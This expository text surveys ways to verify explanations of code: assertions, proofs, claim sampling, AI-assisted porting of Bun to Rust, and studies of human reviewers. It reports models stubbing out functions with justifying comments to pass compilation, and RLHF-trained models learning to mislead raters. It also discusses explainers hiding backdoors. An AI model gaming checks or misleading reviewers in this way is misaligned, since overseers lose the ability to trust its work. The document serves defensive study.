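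A clean result from this tool is therefore poor evidence that a description is correct. If 10% of all descriptions are wrong, about 8% of those the tool does not report are still wrong. Kiecker and colleagues make the same point about passing tests, since the test that would have exposed the error may be missing.

### When the claim is false

Models have more trouble translating false claims than true ones. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, measured how accurately models turn English sentences about Java code into assertions, which are conditions that a computer can test when the code runs. They also built a tool called Monty to improve the translations:

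1. A model writes five candidate translations of the sentence.
2. Monty discards candidates that don't compile, and runs the code on random inputs to find out whether each of the others holds.
3. A model translates each candidate back into English and compares it with the original sentence, clause by clause.
4. Monty keeps the best candidate that holds and the best that fails. If it has both, it asks the user about an input on which they differ.

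One sentence in the study described inserting an element into a list. If the index was valid, the list had to hold the new element at that position afterwards. A model could easily assume that a valid index must be less than the list's length, but that rules out adding an item at the end. Two other candidate formulas differed only when the inserted element was null (no object). A user can choose between them by deciding what should happen in that case, without comparing the formulas themselves.

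The table shows how often the model's first translation was correct, and how often Monty's answer was correct when it gave one.

| Assertions | Model | First translation correct | Monty's answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 true | GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| 96 true | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| 416 true | GPT-oss | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| 416 true | Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| 66 false | GPT-oss | 54.5% | 61.3% |
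| 66 false | Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7% | 22.7% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards assertions that look valid. This is a serious problem when the assertions are meant to catch false claims in an explanation. If a model turns a false claim into a true assertion, the test passes and the claim looks confirmed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may do better than the two open models, but the comparison of those two used only true assertions. Liu and colleagues also warn that the comparison in English is useful for ranking candidates but can't establish that one is correct.

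A developer can make mistranslation less likely by defining the terms in advance. Amrollahi and colleagues gave their models a set of defined terms for each area of law, partly written by hand. For the medical program, someone could define "patient" once, to include records with missing values, and require every check to use that definition. The developer can also withhold the code from the model that writes the checks, as Kang and colleagues did. Similarly, claimcheck withholds the requirement.

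The developer can also test the checks by altering a few claims so that they are certainly false, for example by changing "300 mg" to "250 mg", and having the model translate them into tests too. If those tests pass, the translations are unreliable.

### What a proof settles

A proof covers untested inputs. A verifier such as Dafny turns the code and its contract into logical formulas, and an automatic solver checks them. If the proof succeeds, then whenever the program finishes on a permitted input, its result meets the contract.

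The verifier would have to check all three return statements in the dosage function. Two of them return 0 and `min(mg, 300)`, which can't exceed 300. The third returns 400, so the proof fails at that line, which 10,000 random tests would probably miss. But if the contract permits only ages and weights up to 998, the proof succeeds because it no longer has to cover missing values.

The user must still trust the contract, the verifier, the compiler and the hardware. The contract is usually the weakest of these, since a model may have written it from an English claim.

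*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this weakness by checking the code, its docstring and its contract against one another, using six checks, two for each pair.

- **Code and contract:** Dafny proves that the code meets the contract. GPT-4 also writes new code from the contract alone, and the tool compares its outputs with the original's on five inputs.
- **Docstring and contract:** GPT-4 writes a contract from the docstring, and Dafny tries to prove that it is equivalent to the original contract. GPT-4 also writes a docstring from the contract and compares it with the original docstring.
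- **Docstring and code:** GPT-4 writes code from the docstring, and the tool compares outputs. GPT-4 also writes a docstring from the code and compares it with the original.

The researchers wrote 60 short textbook programs and made four faulty versions of each, for example by weakening the contract or changing the docstring. In all 240 faulty versions, the code still met its contract, so a proof alone would have accepted every one. The six checks together rejected all 240, and they accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when GPT-4 had one attempt at each check and 52 when it had ten.

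Comparing docstrings often failed to detect that one left out information the other included. In one set of 60 faulty versions, the researchers weakened the contract and the docstring together, so that both left out something the code did. With ten attempts, comparing the docstring with one written from the contract rejected only 4 of these versions, while comparing it with one written from the code rejected 43. The other checks caught the rest.

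Sun and colleagues also tried the tool on 50 programs from an outside collection. Seventeen were out of scope, mostly because they used helper functions. The tool rejected nine of the other 33, and six of those nine contained errors that the collection's creators had missed.

Current models would probably write better contracts than GPT-4 did. But Clover requires each docstring to determine the program's output for every input. A summary of a long program can't meet that requirement, so the method is better suited to single functions.

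### How many claims to check

An explanation of a large program may contain thousands of claims, too many to check individually. A developer can check a random sample. If a share *f* of the claims is false, the probability that *n* random claims are all true is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the claims are false, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no false claims is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A developer who checks 300 random claims and finds none false can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the claims are false. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* claims contains no false ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of false claims is 3/*n*.

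Smaller samples are enough to find common errors. If 5% of the claims are false, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one false claim. But if an explanation has 400 claims and only one is false, a sample of 59 has only about a 15% chance (59/400) of including it. To have a 95% chance, the developer would need to check 380 of the 400.

Sampling therefore helps estimate how careful the explainer is in general, but it is a poor way to find one false claim that hides a backdoor. The developer should check every claim about doses, permissions or anything else that could cause serious harm, and sample only from the rest. A script should pick the sample, because an explainer that is concealing something could offer safe claims for checking.

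These calculations assume that the checks never miss a false claim. If the checks catch only 60% of false claims because of bad translations, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of about 1.7% instead of 1%. The limit also doesn't apply to claims about purpose, which have to stay out of the sample.

### Code that no claim covers

A developer could check every claim in an explanation, find them all true and still not know about a backdoor, because the explanation never mentioned it. A larger sample or a better verifier would not help. To find omissions, the developer has to look through the code for parts that no claim describes.

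In the dosage function, the five claims describe the standard dose for one child, the halving, the limit and the log. None describes the lines that return 400 mg for missing values or 0 for children under two. A list of undescribed lines would therefore include `return 400`. The reader would see that the explanation omitted this line and that the claim about the 300 mg limit is false.

A record of which lines ran during the tests can partly replace such a list. After 10,000 random tests, it would probably show that `return 400` never ran. But about 2.4% of the random patients are under two, so `return 0` would have run hundreds of times even though no claim mentions it.

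For a stricter test, the developer makes a mutant, a copy of the function with `age < 24` changed to `age < 12`, and repeats all the checks. Every result stays the same, so no claim depends on the age limit. The developer can then ask the explainer to add a claim about the limit.

It also helps to ask for claims that rule things out, such as "Only weight and kidney disease affect the dose." If the explanation omits another factor, this claim is false. The developer can test it by changing only the patient's age, and random tests would soon refute it by including a child under two.

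For a large program, a list of every line the explanation doesn't describe would be nearly as long as the program. Asking a model to find the important gaps doesn't work well either. *DocPrism* (2025) reports that models prompted in the usual way flag more than 90% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation, partly because they treat ordinary gaps in a high-level description as errors. Its tool reduces this to 14% by concentrating on false statements, so it is of little use for finding omissions.

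A more manageable list contains only the places where the program has an effect, such as returning a dose, writing a file or opening a network connection. A script can collect most of these by static analysis. The dosage function has three return statements and one write to the log. The list would also show that the function returns 400 mg before it reaches the log, so that dose is not logged.

### The Bun port

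In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had to decide whether to accept about a million lines of generated code that nobody could read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he translated Bun, a tool he created for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and the original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once under his supervision, and the translation took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

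Sumner needed to establish one claim, that the new program behaved like the old one. Bun already had a large test suite, written in TypeScript, which could run on either version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests checked about 1.39 million assertions. He accepted the port only after the whole suite had passed on every platform. He also made sure that the tests were really running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. These checks are strong evidence for the behaviour they cover, but few developers of a new program have an older version to compare it with and a test suite like this one.

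At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would use it later, then released the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the library could no longer safely use the memory. The examples show that the reviewers caught serious bugs, but not what share of them.

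At one stage, the models got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The Rust compiler also checks a claim about all inputs. In ordinary Rust code, it rejects programs that use memory after releasing it, which had been a frequent cause of crashes in Bun. Programmers can mark blocks of code as "unsafe" to permit operations that the compiler can't check. About 4% of the new code is in these blocks, so it belongs to the trusted part where memory errors are concerned.

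Sumner says Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found independent evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public.

By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 faults introduced by the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version checked a condition with a command that also added a file to a list. The compiler removes the corresponding Rust command from the version that users receive, so that version never added the file. The developers' debugging version still worked, so testing it could not have revealed the fault.

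Another fault came from a temporary block size. The original program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048 or more, but the port used blocks of 64. This reduced the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The tests had passed, but the comment above the number correctly described it as a placeholder until a later stage of the work. Searching for such comments might have revealed the fault before any user encountered it.

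The count of 19 covers only faults found in the eight weeks after the port was accepted. During that time, the team also began continuous random testing of the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By early July, the testing had run these parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

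## What reviewers do with explanations

For most of the Bun port, Sumner relied on tests, a compiler and model reviewers. Few developers have that many checks. Even with them, a person eventually reads something, such as a claim, a test, a review comment or two conflicting summaries, and the checks protect the developer only if that person notices when something is wrong.

### Judging claims written as code

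A developer who turns an explanation into assertions can read a few short conditions instead of a long program. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people judge such conditions. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, and showed each of them ten short functions, each with a description of its purpose and a model-written assertion about its result. About half of the assertions were incorrect. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was correct.

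The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of those. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

One function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion keeps duplicates from the first list. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

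Suppose 10% of the claims in an explanation are false and a reader judges them as well as these programmers did. About 7% of the claims the reader accepts would still be false. The reader would also reject about a quarter of the true claims, so only about one in six rejected claims would be false.

Readers miss faults that an explanation leaves out, and they can also miss many that it reveals. In the mutation test, GPT-5.2's summaries revealed about 85% of the changes to short programs. If a reader noticed only 49% of those, they would catch about 42% of all the changes. This is only a rough illustration, because judging an assertion is different from reading a summary.

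Experience did not seem to help. Neither years of programming, skill in Python nor practice with assertions predicted how accurate a participant was.

Plain English comments didn't help either, although Kaufman and Murali had predicted they would. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly made no significant difference to accuracy, and participants took longer with them (about 115 seconds, compared with 94 with no comment).

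Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions may have been worse than no comment. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with these comments and 62.7% of the time with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but participants were significantly less accurate than with exact comments. They were also significantly more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Each of these comments described a single assertion, and a summary of a long program leaves out far more.

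Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. To find out how people spent that time, the researchers asked ten more developers to think aloud. Most read the English first, then looked for matching parts in the code. They often thought of an input that would break an assertion, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had, so a reader who suspects nothing may never try one.

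The functions were short, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be just as hard to see.

A computer could have caught all of these incorrect assertions, because each one fails on at least one valid input, so it is better to run an assertion before asking anyone to read it. People are more useful for judging whether an assertion checks enough, since one that is too weak can pass every test. The participants' ratings of how completely a correct assertion described its function rose with the number of bugs it could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18.

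### Reading the program one expects

In the mutation test, GPT-4 sometimes described a textbook algorithm instead of the code it was given. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people make a similar mistake. The study tested 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. The students first read a task description and predicted the correct output for three inputs. They then read a model's code for the task and predicted what the code would return for the same inputs. The researchers reminded them that the code might have bugs, and half of the programs did.

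The students predicted all three outputs correctly in 59% of the tasks when working from the descriptions, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once, although the code returned something else. Only three said explicitly that they had gone wrong by assuming the code worked as described.

One task was to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list. The faulty program reversed the words again after sorting them. Given "dog" and "cat", a correct program returns "god" and "tac", but this one returns "dog" and "cat". A comment in the program even read "reverse the words again". Across all the tasks, comments had no significant effect on the students' success.

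More than half of the students had met Python features they didn't know, so experienced programmers would do better. But professional reviewers also tend to read a description before the code. A summary of what a program was meant to do may affect how they understand the code, even when they do open it.

### Explanations and trust in a model's review

Developers also use explanations to decide whether to follow a model's advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people reviewed nine small changes to a public Python project. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw three of the recommendations alone, three with a list of review comments, and three with the comments and further notes on particular lines of code.

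| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the model | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and notes on the code | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

Trust was significantly higher with the fullest explanation than with none, and agreement was significantly higher with comments than with none. The other differences between conditions could be due to chance.

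Every recommendation matched the decision that the project's maintainers had made, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have risen less, or not at all, when the model was wrong. It does show that explanations can raise trust even when accuracy stays the same, as it did across all three conditions. Participants who saw more explanation agreed more strongly that they could count on the system to be correct all the time.

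If agreement really did fall with the fullest explanation, participants may have found more to dispute. All the written responses that disputed or doubted the model's reasoning came from that condition. One participant thought the model's reasoning contradicted its recommendation and rejected the recommendation. In this experiment, that meant disagreeing with good advice, but checking a recommendation against the reasoning behind it would be valuable when the advice is bad.

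An error in the program that assigned the changes made some appear more often in one condition than in another, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves. Gao and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with some deliberately flawed recommendations.

### Labels that identify model-written code

Reviewers might read code more carefully if they know that a model wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the original code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, showing each one with the label to some participants and without it to others.

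Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) to the time they spent on one 25-line passage, but made little difference for very short or simple passages. The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between points, where short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had only spent more time on it.

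The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found. The extra time may have been useful, because people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs in an earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite.

Twelve participants said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted models expected few logic errors and focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted them less checked the logic. Reviewers who trust models are therefore likely to miss logic errors, which matter most.

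The label also included the request that the model had supposedly received, and 14 participants used that request in their review. Some read it as documentation. Others treated it as a requirement and moved back and forth between the request and the code, which is a good way to notice where the two differ.

### The evidence reviewers ask for

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. Nearly two-thirds said they initially trusted the correctness of AI-written ones less. The table shows how some of their other answers differed between the two.

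| Answer | For human-written code | For AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
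| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Wants to know which parts AI generated and which a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Wants a person to state that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for explanations. Few respondents said that an explanation was their main reason for approving any change, whoever wrote it.

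Reviewers were more likely to use tests on AI-written code but less likely to accept them as sufficient. Their doubt is reasonable if a model also wrote the tests, because those tests can repeat the mistake in the code or leave out the behaviour most likely to fail. Some respondents complained of superficial tests, and one said that models' evidence tends to be too optimistic.

It is more worrying that over half of them would approve AI-written code based mainly on their own reasoning. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment also relied on their own reasoning, and they accepted half of the incorrect assertions. Reviewers who know a project well may do better, but reasoning through cases and running them is safer than reasoning alone, especially since a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is right.

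These are also self-reports. In Gong and colleagues' data, maintainers accepted about 62% of the flagged pull requests from agents other than Copilot, so a description that doesn't match the code often doesn't prevent approval.

Rahman and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Simplifying each change is therefore likely to improve decisions more than labelling its author.

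### More text than people can check

Of the 225 practitioners who answered an open question about approving AI-written changes, 158 said it was harder than approving human-written ones. The most common reason, given by 64 of them, was that the code might not fit the rest of the project or its unwritten rules, which a reviewer can't check by reading the change alone. Forty-two mentioned the size or number of the changes.

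Participants in the assertion experiment took about 105 seconds to make each judgement. At that rate, checking an explanation with 400 claims would take nearly 12 hours, and the reader might still accept half of the false claims.

Reading the code itself would take much longer. In the eye-tracking study, participants looked at the labelled 25-line passage for about 40 seconds, or 1.6 seconds a line. At that pace, a reviewer would need about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks without a break, to read a million lines, the approximate size of the Bun port. The models wrote the port in 11 days. A thorough review would probably take even longer than 440 hours.

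One response is to direct reviewers' attention to the riskiest parts of the code. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, designed such a tool with 17 practitioners. It shows the reviewer an overview of the change, then individual files, then pieces of code, and rates the risk of each file and line. Of 43 surveyed practitioners who saw a demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their total effort and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust.

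Nobody has measured whether it does. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable. The researchers discarded another 54 responses that appeared to come from language models.

A reviewer with limited time has to choose which lines to read, and using risk ratings may be better than reading from the top until tired. But if a model assigns the ratings, a fault in a line it rates as safe will probably get no human attention. The reviewer can reduce this danger by also reading a random sample of the lines rated low-risk.

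### Models trained to win approval

People's errors in judging programs also matter when developers use those judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters can't distinguish a correct program from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models more persuasive without making them better at the tasks. Participants had a few minutes to judge either answers to questions about a long text or programs for coding problems. They accepted wrong programs about 18 percentage points more often when the model had been trained with RLHF, and wrong answers roughly 24 points more often. The trained model's wrong programs tended to be harder to read, and some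 passed every test that the participants wrote for them.

In OpenAI's experiment with a prover and a verifier, the prover was explicitly rewarded for misleading the verifier when it played a deceptive role. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were not told to mislead anyone, but rewarding them for seeming right was enough to make them do so. Those models are now old, and the participants had little time, but people who review generated code normally have little time too.

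The same thing could happen to an explainer. Participants in the assertion experiment were more confident with an incomplete comment than with no comment. If developers rewarded an explainer for its readers' confidence, it could therefore earn the reward while omitting awkward conditions. They should instead reward it for how accurately readers predict the program's behaviour, including on inputs the explainer did not choose.

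### Studies in which explanations helped

Explanations sometimes improve understanding. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 971 first-year engineering students three GPT-4o explanations for each of two short programs. Some students got three general explanations of a program. Others got one about what its function does, one about the underlying concept and one about the program's goal.

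Participants answered more open questions correctly with the varied explanations on all three programs in the study. The differences were about 8 percentage points, for example 47.9% against 40.2% on a program that adds up a list, but the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On multiple-choice questions, nearly everyone did well with either kind of explanation. Every group received explanations, so the study can't show how much they helped compared with having none.

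Other results are more encouraging. People answered more questions correctly with TalkToModel than with a dashboard, and people who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than the model did alone. Kaufman and Murali cite one study in which annotations containing formally verified assertions improved people's understanding of programs, and another in which comments that a system generated using expert guidance improved developers' understanding.

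In most of these cases, the reader didn't have to check whether the explanation was right. A verifier had proved the assertions, experts had guided the comments, and TalkToModel had computed its answers by running code. The students' programs were so short and conventional that GPT-4o could probably describe them accurately. These studies are evidence that a correct explanation can help someone understand a program, but they don't show that readers would notice an incorrect one.

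It therefore makes sense to check an explanation by other means before using it to understand the program. For example, a developer can test each claim about the medical program, then give the claims that pass to a doctor who needs to know how the program chooses doses.

### Arranging a review

None of these experiments compared showing the explanation before the code with showing it afterwards. But the students' mistakes suggest that a reader who already knows what the code should do may see that instead of what it does. For a short function that could cause serious harm, it is probably better to read the code before the explanation. In a long program, the reader needs the explanation to find the right function, but can then put it aside and work out what the code does before looking at the explanation again.

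It also helps to write down a prediction before running the code. According to the explanation of the dosage function, no patient gets more than 300 mg. A developer who relies on this claim would predict 300 mg for an adult whose age and weight are both missing, but the function returns 400 mg. Comparing the two shows the developer that the claim is false and that they had believed it.

Someone other than the explainer should choose the input used to test an explanation's claim, and it should be one on which the claim might fail. Reviewers could also be required to name and run at least one such input before they approve a change, so that they look for a counterexample even when nothing seems suspicious.

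Another safeguard, based on the students' task, is for the reader to write down what the request calls for and, separately, what the code returns. If the two answers always match, even for code with known faults, the reader is probably not working out what the code does.

Evidence attached to an explanation should let the reader check something without trusting the explainer. The original request is useful because reviewers can compare it with the code. The exact commands and their output are also useful, as is a list of what nobody has tested. It should be clear whether a person checked the tests' expected results or a model supplied them. The name of someone who understands the change and will maintain it gives the reviewer a person to question. A plain-English paraphrase of an assertion is less useful and may do harm if it leaves out a condition.

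A team can also measure how well its own reviewers catch false claims, much as the mutation test measures summaries. Someone adds false claims to an explanation, keeps a list of them and counts how many the reviewers reject. The reviewers should know that this happens from time to time, and someone must remove the false claims before anyone relies on the explanation. If the reviewers reject 20 of 40 false claims, their true detection rate is probably between 35% and 65%, and the team should not rely on reading alone to check any important claim.
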